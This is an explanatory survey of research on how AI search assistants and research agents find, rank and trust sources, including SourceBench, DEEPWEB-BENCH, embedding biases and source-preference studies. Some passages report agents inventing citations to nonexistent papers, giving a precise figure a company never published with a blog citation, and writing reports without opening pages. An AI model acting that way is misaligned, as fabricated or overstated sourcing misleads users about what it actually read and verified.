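Only SourceBench's accuracy measure gives a higher score for primary sources. A page gets 5 if it supports its claims with primary sources and 4 if it agrees with the consensus and has secondary support such as news reports. That one-point difference changes the overall score by 1.5/47.5, or about 3.2 points out of 100. If a page of the California Civil Code lost two points on the author measure because it names no author, its overall score would fall by about 4.2 points. A law-firm post with a lawyer's name and a link to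 the statute could therefore score higher than the statute itself. SourceBench is a reasonable measure of whether a page is pleasant and safe to rely on, but not of whether assistants cite originals.

GPT-5 came first with 89.1 points, and the search tool Tavily came last with 78.3. Google's top five results scored 79.9. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. Jin and colleagues calibrated the grader on only 45 pages that two graduate students had marked by hand. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

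Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, sort sources in a way that is closer to the distinction between originals and commentary. Their benchmark asks for figures about companies and industries, such as a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle, and each source behind a reference answer gets one of four labels:

- T1: company filings, official disclosures and final regulations
- T2: research with a published method, and formal statistical datasets
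- T3: reputable media, and reports by analysts at banks and brokers
- T4: informal or unverified sources

These tiers work well for checking what a company reported, but they would work badly for judging whether a drug is effective, where a systematic review should rank above a company's own disclosure. Xie and colleagues also labeled the sources behind the benchmark's answers, not the sources the tested agents cited, so the tiers can't show how often agents use filings.

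The best of nine systems scored only 33%, and two annotators sorted 500 of the failures by cause. Failure to find a publicly available authoritative source accounted for only 12% to 14%. Among the four strongest models, 31% of failures came from errors in combining the right figures, and 18% from what the researchers call "silent source choice". One question asked for a figure that the company did not publish. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number anyway and cited an anonymous blog, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available.

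This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that poor queries were the most common failure on BrowseComp. The tasks probably explain the difference. BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are hard to find, whereas listed companies must publish their accounts in predictable places. Statutes are more like company accounts in this respect, although the person asking may not know which statute applies.

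### Earlier tests with news articles

Researchers can easily check whether assistants cite original news articles, because they can start from an article and know which page an assistant should cite. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. They also often linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News when the publisher's own version was available.

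In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader study, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. The assistants were versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that are now more than a year old, so neither study is a good guide to error rates at the end of 2026.

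The Tow Center's design is still worth reusing, because it tests whether a citation leads to the original and not just to a respectable site. Even an exact copy of a news article may lack a correction the publisher made later, and it sends the reader to a site that can't answer questions about the reporting.

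## Why do assistants find commentary more easily than originals?

Assistants come across commentary first partly because its wording is often much closer to what people type into a search box. An explainer about a statute mostly uses different words from the statute itself, whereas a copy of a news article uses the same words as the original. Other reasons are that search tools may rank commentary higher, some sites charge for access or block automated visitors, and some agents settle on whatever they read early.

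### Everyday questions and official wording

Someone whose heating is about to be cut off probably won't search for the "Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program", the US federal scheme that might help. In *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) measured how much such differences in wording affect search. Sapru collected 51 federal rules about who can get benefits and wrote 25 questions about them, each once in an agency's language and once in everyday language. One of the search tools tested was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put the right rule among its top five results for all 25 agency versions, but for only 11 of the everyday versions. On average, the agency versions shared 63% of their content words with the right rule, compared with 11% for the everyday versions.

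The size of the drop is only a rough guide, because the test used 25 questions, all written by one person. But the test was easier than the open web in one respect, because the collection contained only the rules, with no explainers that could match the everyday questions. On the web, a page called "What to do if your heat is about to be shut off" would compete with the rules for the same five places.

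Questions about statutes seem to have this problem more than most. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) measured the overlap in wording between questions about housing statutes and the passages that answered them, and compared it with the overlap in two general collections of questions. The test statistic was about 0.6 in both comparisons, which means that at some level of overlap, the share of question-passage pairs below that level differed by about 60 percentage points between the statute questions and the general ones.

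Translating the question into official terms helps. When Sapru added a hand-made list that linked phrases like "food stamps" to the official names, BM25 found the right rule for 20 of the 25 everyday questions. The same process produced the list and the questions, so this score is probably close to the best such a list could do. A capable language model can translate the terms itself when it writes its search queries, but it doesn't always do so. Yu and colleagues logged agents' failures on hard search questions and often saw an agent repeat a query, or barely change it, after it had returned nothing useful.

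### How an embedding scores a match

Many search tools now try to match meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. During training it learns to give similar lists to a question and a passage that answers it. *Finding the Law* (2023) describes a tool of this kind for statutes, with one encoder for questions and another for articles of law. The usual measure of similarity between a question *q* and a document *d* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

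score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

To get *q* · *d*, the tool multiplies each number in *q* by the matching number in *d* and adds the results. |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *q*. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In this invented example, each text has three numbers. The first measures how much everyday talk about hacks the text contains, the second how much statutory drafting, and the third how much it deals with time limits.

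| Text | Everyday talk | Statutory drafting | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have to tell customers about a hack?" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A law firm's explainer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Section 1798.82 of the Civil Code | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The explainer scores (9 + 0 + 4) / (√13 × √14), or 0.96. The statute scores (3 + 0 + 4) / (√13 × √14), or 0.52. Both texts contain the deadline and have the same number for time limits, so the gap comes entirely from their style. If the assistant rewrites the question in the statute's vocabulary, the question's numbers become 1, 3 and 1. The statute's score then rises to 0.97 and the explainer's falls to 0.64.

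Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a simple meaning. A well-trained model should also learn that style matters less than whether the passage answers the question. Results are mixed on how well models do this with statutes.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that embeddings beat BM25 on questions about Korean statutes, and took this as a sign that users and statutes use different words. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, found the opposite. On 264 questions from Polish bar entrance exams, BM25 ranked the right article first out of 82,508 for 61.7% of the questions, compared with 52.3% for embeddings. The exam questions probably explain this, because a state commission wrote them and each one names the act it is about, which makes word matching unusually easy. Questions from members of the public who don't know which act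 applies are closer to the Korean case.

Cengiz raised the figure to 72.3%. For some of the articles, a language model wrote a summary and a few questions the article would answer, and the search tool matched users' questions against those texts too. In effect, this attached commentary to the statute, so that a search worded like commentary would lead to the law. The 72.3% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because every article that was a correct answer had a summary, compared with only 27% of all articles. Much of the gain also came from a separate step, in which a language model reordered the best candidates.

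### Short, early and literal matches

Embedding models also have habits that have little to do with meaning. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and recorded which of the two each model scored higher. The models preferred:

- an answer at the start of a document to the same answer further down
- a single sentence to the same sentence followed by its context
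- the query's exact spelling of a name to a variant of it
- a document that repeated the name to one that didn't

The next test combined these features. One document named the subject three times but didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The best of eight models picked the document with the answer in 8% of 250 pairs, and the worst in 0.4%.

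Nobody writes documents like these, so the 8% doesn't measure how often real searches go wrong, but the direction of the bias still disadvantages originals. A typical explainer is short, names its topic in the title and first line, and answers the question straight away, while a statute is long and full of definitions and exceptions. California's SB 446 is especially awkward because it opens with a digest of the old standard, so a tool that gives too much weight to openings would match the act partly on the rule it replaced.

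Most of the models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested are old by now. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten more recent ones on documents of different lengths, using a score out of 100 that rewards putting the right document near the top. All ten did worse as documents got longer. The best overall, inf-retriever-v1, fell from 74.7 on documents of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) to 54.7 on those of about 1,500 to 2,000. To measure the effect of position, Zeng and colleagues used

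*PSI* = 1 − (lowest score at any position) / (highest score at any position)

In the shortest documents, a model's score at its worst answer position was on average about 18% lower than at its best. In the longest documents, it was about 41% lower. Most models did worse when the answer came late, but NV-Embed-v2 did better.

The preference for early text seems to come largely from training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on documents with the answer at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly across all three. Each model came to favour the position most common in its training data. Spreading the answers evenly reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% without an obvious loss of accuracy. Common training sets have most of their answers near the start, so developers could probably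 remove a lot of this bias by choosing different data.

Splitting documents into short passages, as many RAG systems do, also makes a search less likely to miss text near the end of a document, but it creates a different problem for law. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) points out that legal documents often put definitions in appendices. A definition in its own passage may never mention the subject of the question, so the search tool is unlikely to return it.

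### Pages written to rank

Web search engines use many signals besides similarity, and publishers try to influence these signals through search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and arranging pages so that they rank high. The California legislature gains nothing if section 1798.82 ranks first, but a law firm that wants clients has good reason to put the user's question in the title, answer it in the first paragraph and get other sites to link to the page.

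It is hard to say how much of commentary's lead in search rankings comes from SEO, because plain wording and an early answer make a page a better match for the question even if the writer never thought about search engines. Most people who ask about a breach deadline would rather read an explainer than the Civil Code, so ranking the explainer first serves them well. The ranking only becomes a problem when an assistant needs the original and treats the top results as the best evidence. Anthropic noticed this in its early research agents, which chose content farms over more authoritative pages that ranked lower.

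An assistant can avoid much of the competition from commentary by restricting a search to an official site, as ChatGPT has done far more often since August 2026. But it first has to identify the site that holds the original, and that site's consumer pages may still rank above the text of the law.

### Originals that won't open

An assistant may find the original's address but be unable to read what is there. Journals charge for many articles, and some sites block automated visitors. Some official databases use scripts to build the page in the reader's browser, so a tool that simply downloads the page may get almost no text. Older documents may exist only as scanned images. Explainers rarely have these problems, because their publishers want as many visitors as possible.

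The obstacles differ between fields. Anyone can read California's statutes for free, so in law the obstacles are mostly technical. In medicine, price matters more. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports on the papers that seven research agents cited on a question in heart physiology. Of the papers that existed, 37% were closed or behind a paywall. Agents can therefore cite a paywalled paper, but the paywall may well keep them from reading more than the abstract, in which case the citation suggests more reading than the agent did.

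Two of the papers that Romanov and colleagues gave to models were available only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text garbled the exponents. The papers reported how strongly calcium binds to a protein, often as a power of ten, so an error of one in the exponent makes the value ten times too large or too small. A later review that had copied the number correctly would have been the safer source.

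### What an agent reads first

Even when the original turns up in the results and opens without trouble, the agent may still favor what it read earlier. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied six research agents from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Perplexity using DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks they introduced in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* They grouped the passages each agent retrieved by meaning, ranked the groups by relevance to the question, and checked which ones the agent had used.

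The agents used far fewer passages from later searches than from early ones, and they tended to neglect more of the important material as they went on, even when the later results were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the "anchor effect". If explainers fill the first page of results and the statute only turns up in the fourth search, the agent is less likely to use the statute.

Repetition mattered too. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and each of the six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. If a statute and ten law-firm posts all give the same 30-day deadline, they probably belong to the same group, and the group counts as used whichever of them the agent relied on, so the study doesn't quite show that agents will favor the ten posts over the statute. The result is more worrying for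 details that only the original contains, such as a ground for delay that most summaries leave out.

Zhan and colleagues chose their tasks because they provoked errors, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions. Their study also can't show that order caused the neglect, since early and late results differ in other ways.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested order directly by keeping the documents the same and changing only how the search tool ranked them. Each document in a fixed pool had a score *Y* between −1 (evidence against a claim) and 1 (evidence for it). The pool's verdict is the average over all *N* documents:

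*θ* = (*Y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *Y*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

They compared *θ*, the average over the whole pool, with the average over the documents the agent read. If a pool has three studies for a claim (each scored 1) and three against (each scored −1), *θ* is 0. An agent that reads only the first four gets an average of 0.5 if the supporting studies come first and −0.5 if the opposing ones do.

Real agents behaved somewhat like this. When two small open models searched on 200 questions from medical reviews, reversing the order moved the average by 0.24. With a publicly available research agent and debatable claims, it moved the average by 0.58 after two documents. Both versions of each run began with the same query, but by the fourth search the agent's queries differed in 64% of the pairs and the sequence of documents it had read differed in 75%. So a ranking affects both which pages an agent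 opens first and what it looks for next.

Xiao and colleagues did another 4,800 runs. In half of them the agent decided when to stop searching, which it did after about five rounds on average, and in the other half it had to complete ten. They also compared the agent's own choice of documents with a random choice. The effect that stopping had on the evidence the agent read varied almost at random when they repeated a run, but the effect of choosing documents was much more consistent. That suggests that making an agent search for longer would help less than making it choose better, at least with these small models. The pools contained studies on both sides of a question rather than originals and commentary, so the experiment supports the general point about order but did not test which type of source agents prefer.

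Some agents don't open pages even when they can. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. The one built on an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched within them. The one built on an Anthropic model had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote all 18 reports from the text returned with its search results. The study covered only one task and one configuration of each agent, and both companies' filings are easy to find.

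### Asking for originals directly

Romanov and colleagues tried telling research agents to find primary sources, which might seem to solve many of these problems. A 2006 review had collected measurements of how calcium binds to cardiac troponin C, a protein that helps control the heartbeat, from 19 primary papers. The researchers told seven agents to find up to 20 primary articles on the subject published before 2005, and ran each agent five times.

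The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of the 19 papers on average, and between 37% and 74% in individual runs. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised tool for searching the literature, found 29.5%. Two agents also cited papers that didn't exist, which accounted for 45% of the distinct papers cited by Qwen3.7-Plus and 29% of those cited by GLM-5.2. The other five agents invented none.

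Reading the papers was much easier for the models than finding them. When Romanov and colleagues handed GPT-5.5 eight of the papers, it extracted 90.3% of the values and experimental conditions correctly, using instructions it had written itself. When it had to find the papers first, it got 37.1%.

Lack of access may explain part of the shortfall, as Romanov and colleagues suggest. They could get only 18 of the 19 papers themselves. The 19 are also one team's selection from a large literature, and an agent got no credit for finding other good papers. Still, someone who asked for the evidence behind those measurements would have received a report that included about half of it, with no indication that there was more.

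*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on a larger scale. Seven agents were given only the topics of 72 well-known surveys of research on language models, which sort 3,815 papers into categories. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the surveys' papers, or about 11 of the 53 in an average survey. Because o3 dates from 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer agents. The best of these found 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, but a smaller share of the papers it listed was relevant.

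Paywalls can't be the main reason here, since most research on language models is free to read. Taste surely explains part of the gap, because two experts surveying the same topic wouldn't choose the same 53 papers either. But in 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the experts' own survey, whose reference list contained every paper the agent was supposed to find.

### The search tool or the model?

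Better models won't fix everything on this list, because the search tool produces the similarity scores and rankings, and sites impose the paywalls, blocks and scripts. The model controls how it words a query, whether it opens a page, how much weight it gives to what it read first, and when it stops.

The clearest evidence that the models contribute to the problem comes from DeepHalluBench, where agents neglected later results even when the search tool had placed the more relevant passages there. The pattern remained when Zhan and colleagues tried a stronger underlying model. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, both the tool and the model contributed, because the tool set the order of the results and that order influenced the model's later searches. The effects of model and tool can't be separated in the troponin and TaxoBench results, since each company's agent combines its own model with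 its own search tool. To separate them, researchers would have to run several models on one search tool, and one model on several tools.

Even so, the model can work around many of the tool's faults. It can rewrite the question in official language, limit the search to the right site, or look for a free copy of a paper. The simplest method is to follow the commentary's own citations. Pillsbury's post cites the exact subsection of the Civil Code for the 30-day deadline, so an agent that has found only the post can find the statute with one more search.

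## Which source does a model believe when two disagree?

An assistant that has read both section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code and Di Giacomo's post has two incompatible deadlines for reporting a data breach. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The assistant can resolve it using the content, for example by comparing dates, or it can go by who published each text. A source preference is a tendency to favour a text because of where it comes from, with the content held equal.

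Studies by three research groups in 2026 found that models strongly prefer some sources over others. Models mostly favour official and well-known sources, but repeating a weaker source can reverse the preference. The preference for official sources may favour statutes, but none of the studies compared an original with commentary on it.

### Relevance before credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that the signs of credibility people look for had little effect on which source the language models they tested followed. They collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which one its answer followed. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders,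 and its win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer followed it.

They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding a first line that stated the question and said the text was about it raised the win rate substantially.

The models tested, which included Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are all long out of date. Wan and colleagues also didn't show them web addresses or publication dates, so the study is weak evidence of how a model treats a page it knows to be official. Even among these models, GPT-4 was a partial exception, because the similarity between a paragraph's embedding and the question's didn't predict whether the model favored that paragraph. The result still matters because closeness to the question also helps an explainer rank high in search. If newer models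 keep any of this tendency, a page that repeats the user's question in its title is more likely both to be found and to be believed.

### A ranking of invented sources

To measure the effect of a source's name, researchers have to remove everything else that might favour one text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with fictional people, buildings, companies and events. They changed one fact about each, such as a date of birth, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They gave the model each pair as two plain tables that differed only in that fact. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

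They tested 13 open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model had to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. The preference score is

*SP* = *P*(A with sources shown) − *P*(A without sources)

where both probabilities are rescaled so that A and B add up to 1.

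Suppose two tables, A and B, give different birth dates for a fictional woman. Without sources, the model gives A's date a probability of 0.36 and B's 0.54, with the remaining 0.10 going to other outputs. Excluding those outputs, A's share is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40. The researchers then attribute table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, and the probabilities become 0.57 and 0.38. A's share is now 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60, so *SP* is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, a shift of 20 percentage points towards the registry's answer. Subtracting the original share accounts for the model's initial preference for B, which may have come from B's position in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues also ran every pair in both orders.

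All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and overall, government ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also ranked higher than smaller ones. An academic title made only a slight difference.

When two equally plausible tables have no sources, the sensible response is to say the question can't be answered. The researchers added that option in a separate test, but most models rarely chose it. Gemma-3 27B gave it an average probability of 20.0% without sources and 9.5% with them, while Qwen2.5 72B's average rose from 29.8% to 40.2%. The order of preference among sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

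### What repetition does to the ranking

The preference for government sources turned out to be easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in score (points) | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
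| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 | Government |

The models reacted strongly to seeing the same user's table twice, even though the second copy added no evidence. They reacted only weakly to seeing a second user's name, which might have been some extra evidence.

This is worrying when a search returns one copy of a statute and several law-firm posts that state the old rule. Stronger models may be better at telling copies from independent evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of a note saying that several reports shared one source, while two small models ignored it.

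Schuster and colleagues first tried a prompt that told models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, one of their smallest models, which means that they trained the existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The training minimised

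*L* = 0.2 × *D*(old model, new model) + 0.8 × *D*(old model, new model with a table repeated)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and equals 0 when they are identical. Because the old model never receives a repeated table, the first term keeps the model's original preferences, and the second penalises it when a repeated table changes its answer.

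Together with a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to types of source not used in training.

The evidence is limited to one small model choosing between two answers about fictional tables. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, so a model that wrongly favoured a famous newspaper over an obscure statute would do so even more consistently.

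### Familiar names and identical content

Models learn the reputations of real publishers in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them which of two news stories or research papers was better, for example which story met higher journalistic standards. The two had the same meaning but carried different publishers' names. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

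Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose papers carrying the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. So models don't simply pick the most famous name, and the journal's name probably is some evidence of quality for a medical paper.

The results for news are harder to defend. Khan and colleagues had an agent choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones it chose. For instance, it chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

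Telling the agent not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes made the preference stronger. But in a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. This may be because models are better at applying a criterion they are given than at ignoring one they already use. If so, "use the version in force on this date" should work better than "don't be swayed by the publisher", though the study tested neither instruction.

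Asking a model to judge its sources' credibility may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a small open model rate how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before revising its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

It is also hard to learn a model's preferences by asking about them. Khan and colleagues found that agreement between stated preferences and actual choices varied widely across models and kinds of source. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, asking which source was more credible reversed a significant preference in 38 of 195 cases. A company that wants to know which sources its assistant favours should therefore look at what the assistant does with conflicting pages.

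GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X, so the model evidently didn't link the two reliably. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such gaps by inventing names that look trustworthy. For example, a private site with an official-sounding name could perhaps gain some of the preference that models give to governments.

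### Preferences in live searches

In an ordinary search, different sites rarely offer identical items, so an agent may choose one site more often because its items are better. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by matching items on how well they met a request. They ran 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers.

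Each search returned up to ten results, and a separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, with the sources hidden. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also rotated every list until each result had appeared once in every position, so that no result would be favored just for being at the top.

A raw win rate would still be misleading, because some sites face weaker competition than others. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from the results of many pairwise contests, much as chess ratings do. If the average site has a strength of 1 and another site has a strength of *s*, the second site's preference score is

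*τ* = (*s* − 1) / (*s* + 1 + *ν*√*s*)

The number *ν* allows for ties, in which the agent selected both items or neither. With *s* = 4 and *ν* = 5, for example, *τ* is 3 / 15, or 0.20, so the model predicts that the agent will select the site's items 20 percentage points more often than the average site's.

Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others. For the four most common sites in each of the three fields, 110 of the 144 agent-site pairs showed a clear preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 agents preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

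To see whether these preferences could beat quality, Song and colleagues paired items where one met exactly one requirement more than the other. They counted only comparisons in which the agent selected one of the two items:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

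The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name. The requirements covered only what users had asked for, and a preferred site may offer something else that influenced the agent's choice, such as fuller descriptions. Agents also picked the "worse" item in 19% of neutral pairs, where neither site had a clear advantage.

Two further experiments isolated the effect of a site's name. In one, the researchers hid the web addresses and site names, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. For most agents, nearly all of this change came from the web address alone.

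In the other experiment, the researchers swapped the source labels within pairs of matched items without changing the titles or content. Agents chose the same research paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had a preferred site's label than when it had an avoided site's. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points. It was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the product with the preferred label about 82% of the time. The effect on hotels was usually smaller, and for three agents it wasn't statistically significant.

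### How training can create a preference

Song and colleagues also showed how an agent could acquire such a preference without anyone intending it. They invented pairs of shopping sites, such as Kelto and Varnis, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. DPO makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. In the better response, the model always chose the product that met the request more fully, whichever site it came from.

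In one version of the training data, Kelto had the better product in 80% of the pairs. The researchers then tested the models on products that met the request equally well. Averaged over the invented pairs of sites, the models chose the favoured site 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. When the site had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, the rate stayed at about 50%.

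The same method can weaken a model's existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on evenly balanced examples, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

This suggests that accurate feedback can have side effects, though it doesn't establish where today's commercial models got their preferences. If official sites are right in most of a model's training examples, the model may learn to follow them even when the page is visibly out of date. It could instead learn to favour explainers if human graders tend to like answers based on readable pages.

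Agents also relied more on a site's name when information was missing. If a listing left out the price, they sometimes justified choosing a preferred site by saying it was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, the preferred site's share fell by 3 to 28 points across all five models they tested. Telling agents that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the *other* site was usually cheap lowered the share by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaced one assumption about price with another.

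Search snippets about the law also leave out a lot, often including the date. An assistant that sees an undated sentence from a well-known firm might assume the firm keeps its pages up to date. Klinedinst's outdated summary shows why the assistant should open the page and check the date.

### Do stronger models resist a confident source?

Many of the models in these studies are small or old, so stronger ones might do better. Tests published between May and November 2026 gave mixed results that depended on what made the source look authoritative.

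Calling a source "verified" can be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", a certain wrong answer was correct. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had less effect than the "verified" note.

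The note had no named publisher and no evidence, so the models had only its claim that someone had verified the answer. Anyone can put that claim on a web page. In most of the models, the note also had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Training a model not to flatter its users evidently doesn't keep it from accepting a wrong answer stated confidently in a document.

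Precise numbers can have a similar effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity. In one case, an analyst said a company kept 49% of its customers, while the other estimates averaged about 82%. The analyst's margin of error was far too small for the size of the survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed this and called the figure suspicious, but still estimated 52% to 55%.

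The study measures such influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (focal source's estimate − average of the others)

The score measures how far a model moved towards the analyst's figure, from 0 if it ignored the analyst to 1 if it adopted the figure. Here the analyst's figure was 49%, and a model that ignored it would have estimated 82%, so an estimate of 55% scores (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of methods increased a source's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. The models could usually recognise the impossible margin of error when they saw the claim alone and were told to review it.

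Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They call the result blanket scepticism, because models that came to trust the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That description seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. But a real assistant wouldn't be told in advance which error to look for, and the more general instruction to check the statistics reduced GPT-5.4's trust in both kinds by similar amounts.

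A formal style doesn't always make a document more persuasive. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models documents that contradicted something the models had shown they knew. Each false claim appeared as a casual post, an encyclopedia entry or a scientific article. For most models, the format made little difference to whether they did the task with the false document, but Claude Sonnet 5 was less likely to do so when the document was more formal.

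In a multiple-choice version of the test, only about a third of answers mentioned the conflict between sources, and some models noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. In the more realistic tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, where the errors were subtler.

These documents conflicted with the model's memory, not with another document. If a law changed recently, the document may be right and the memory out of date, in which case the model should follow the document. Telling the user that the rule changed would still help, since they may have read the old one elsewhere.

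*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to judge the logic of comments that carried source labels. The labels biased the people more than the models.

### A statute against a blog post

None of these studies gave a model a statute and an outdated post about it, so they can only suggest what would happen. The government came first in Schuster and colleagues' ranking, which suggests that an assistant might follow the statute, but there are several reasons to doubt that this result would carry over.

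An official source isn't always the original. A model that simply favoured government sites would pick the California Attorney General's summary of the breach law over GovBuddy's copy of the act itself. This problem hardly arises in the invented conflicts, because a civil registry is both an official source and the original record of a birth date.

The two tables in those conflicts also had the same format and differed in only one fact, so no other difference between them could outweigh the source's name. A statute and a blog post differ in length, vocabulary and how directly they answer the question. If models still favour text that closely matches the question, as they did in 2024, that would favour the post. Repetition would also favour the post if the search found five posts with the old rule and one copy of the new one.

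An assistant also can't tell from a publisher's name which version of a law applies. The old and new versions of section 1798.82, for example, come from the same legislature, so only the date or the text of the amendment shows which one is in force.

A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a discussion of open problems in the field, suggests varying a source's authority separately from its persuasiveness and marking in advance which source should prevail. Otherwise, a model that is just easy to persuade can look like one that corrects itself.

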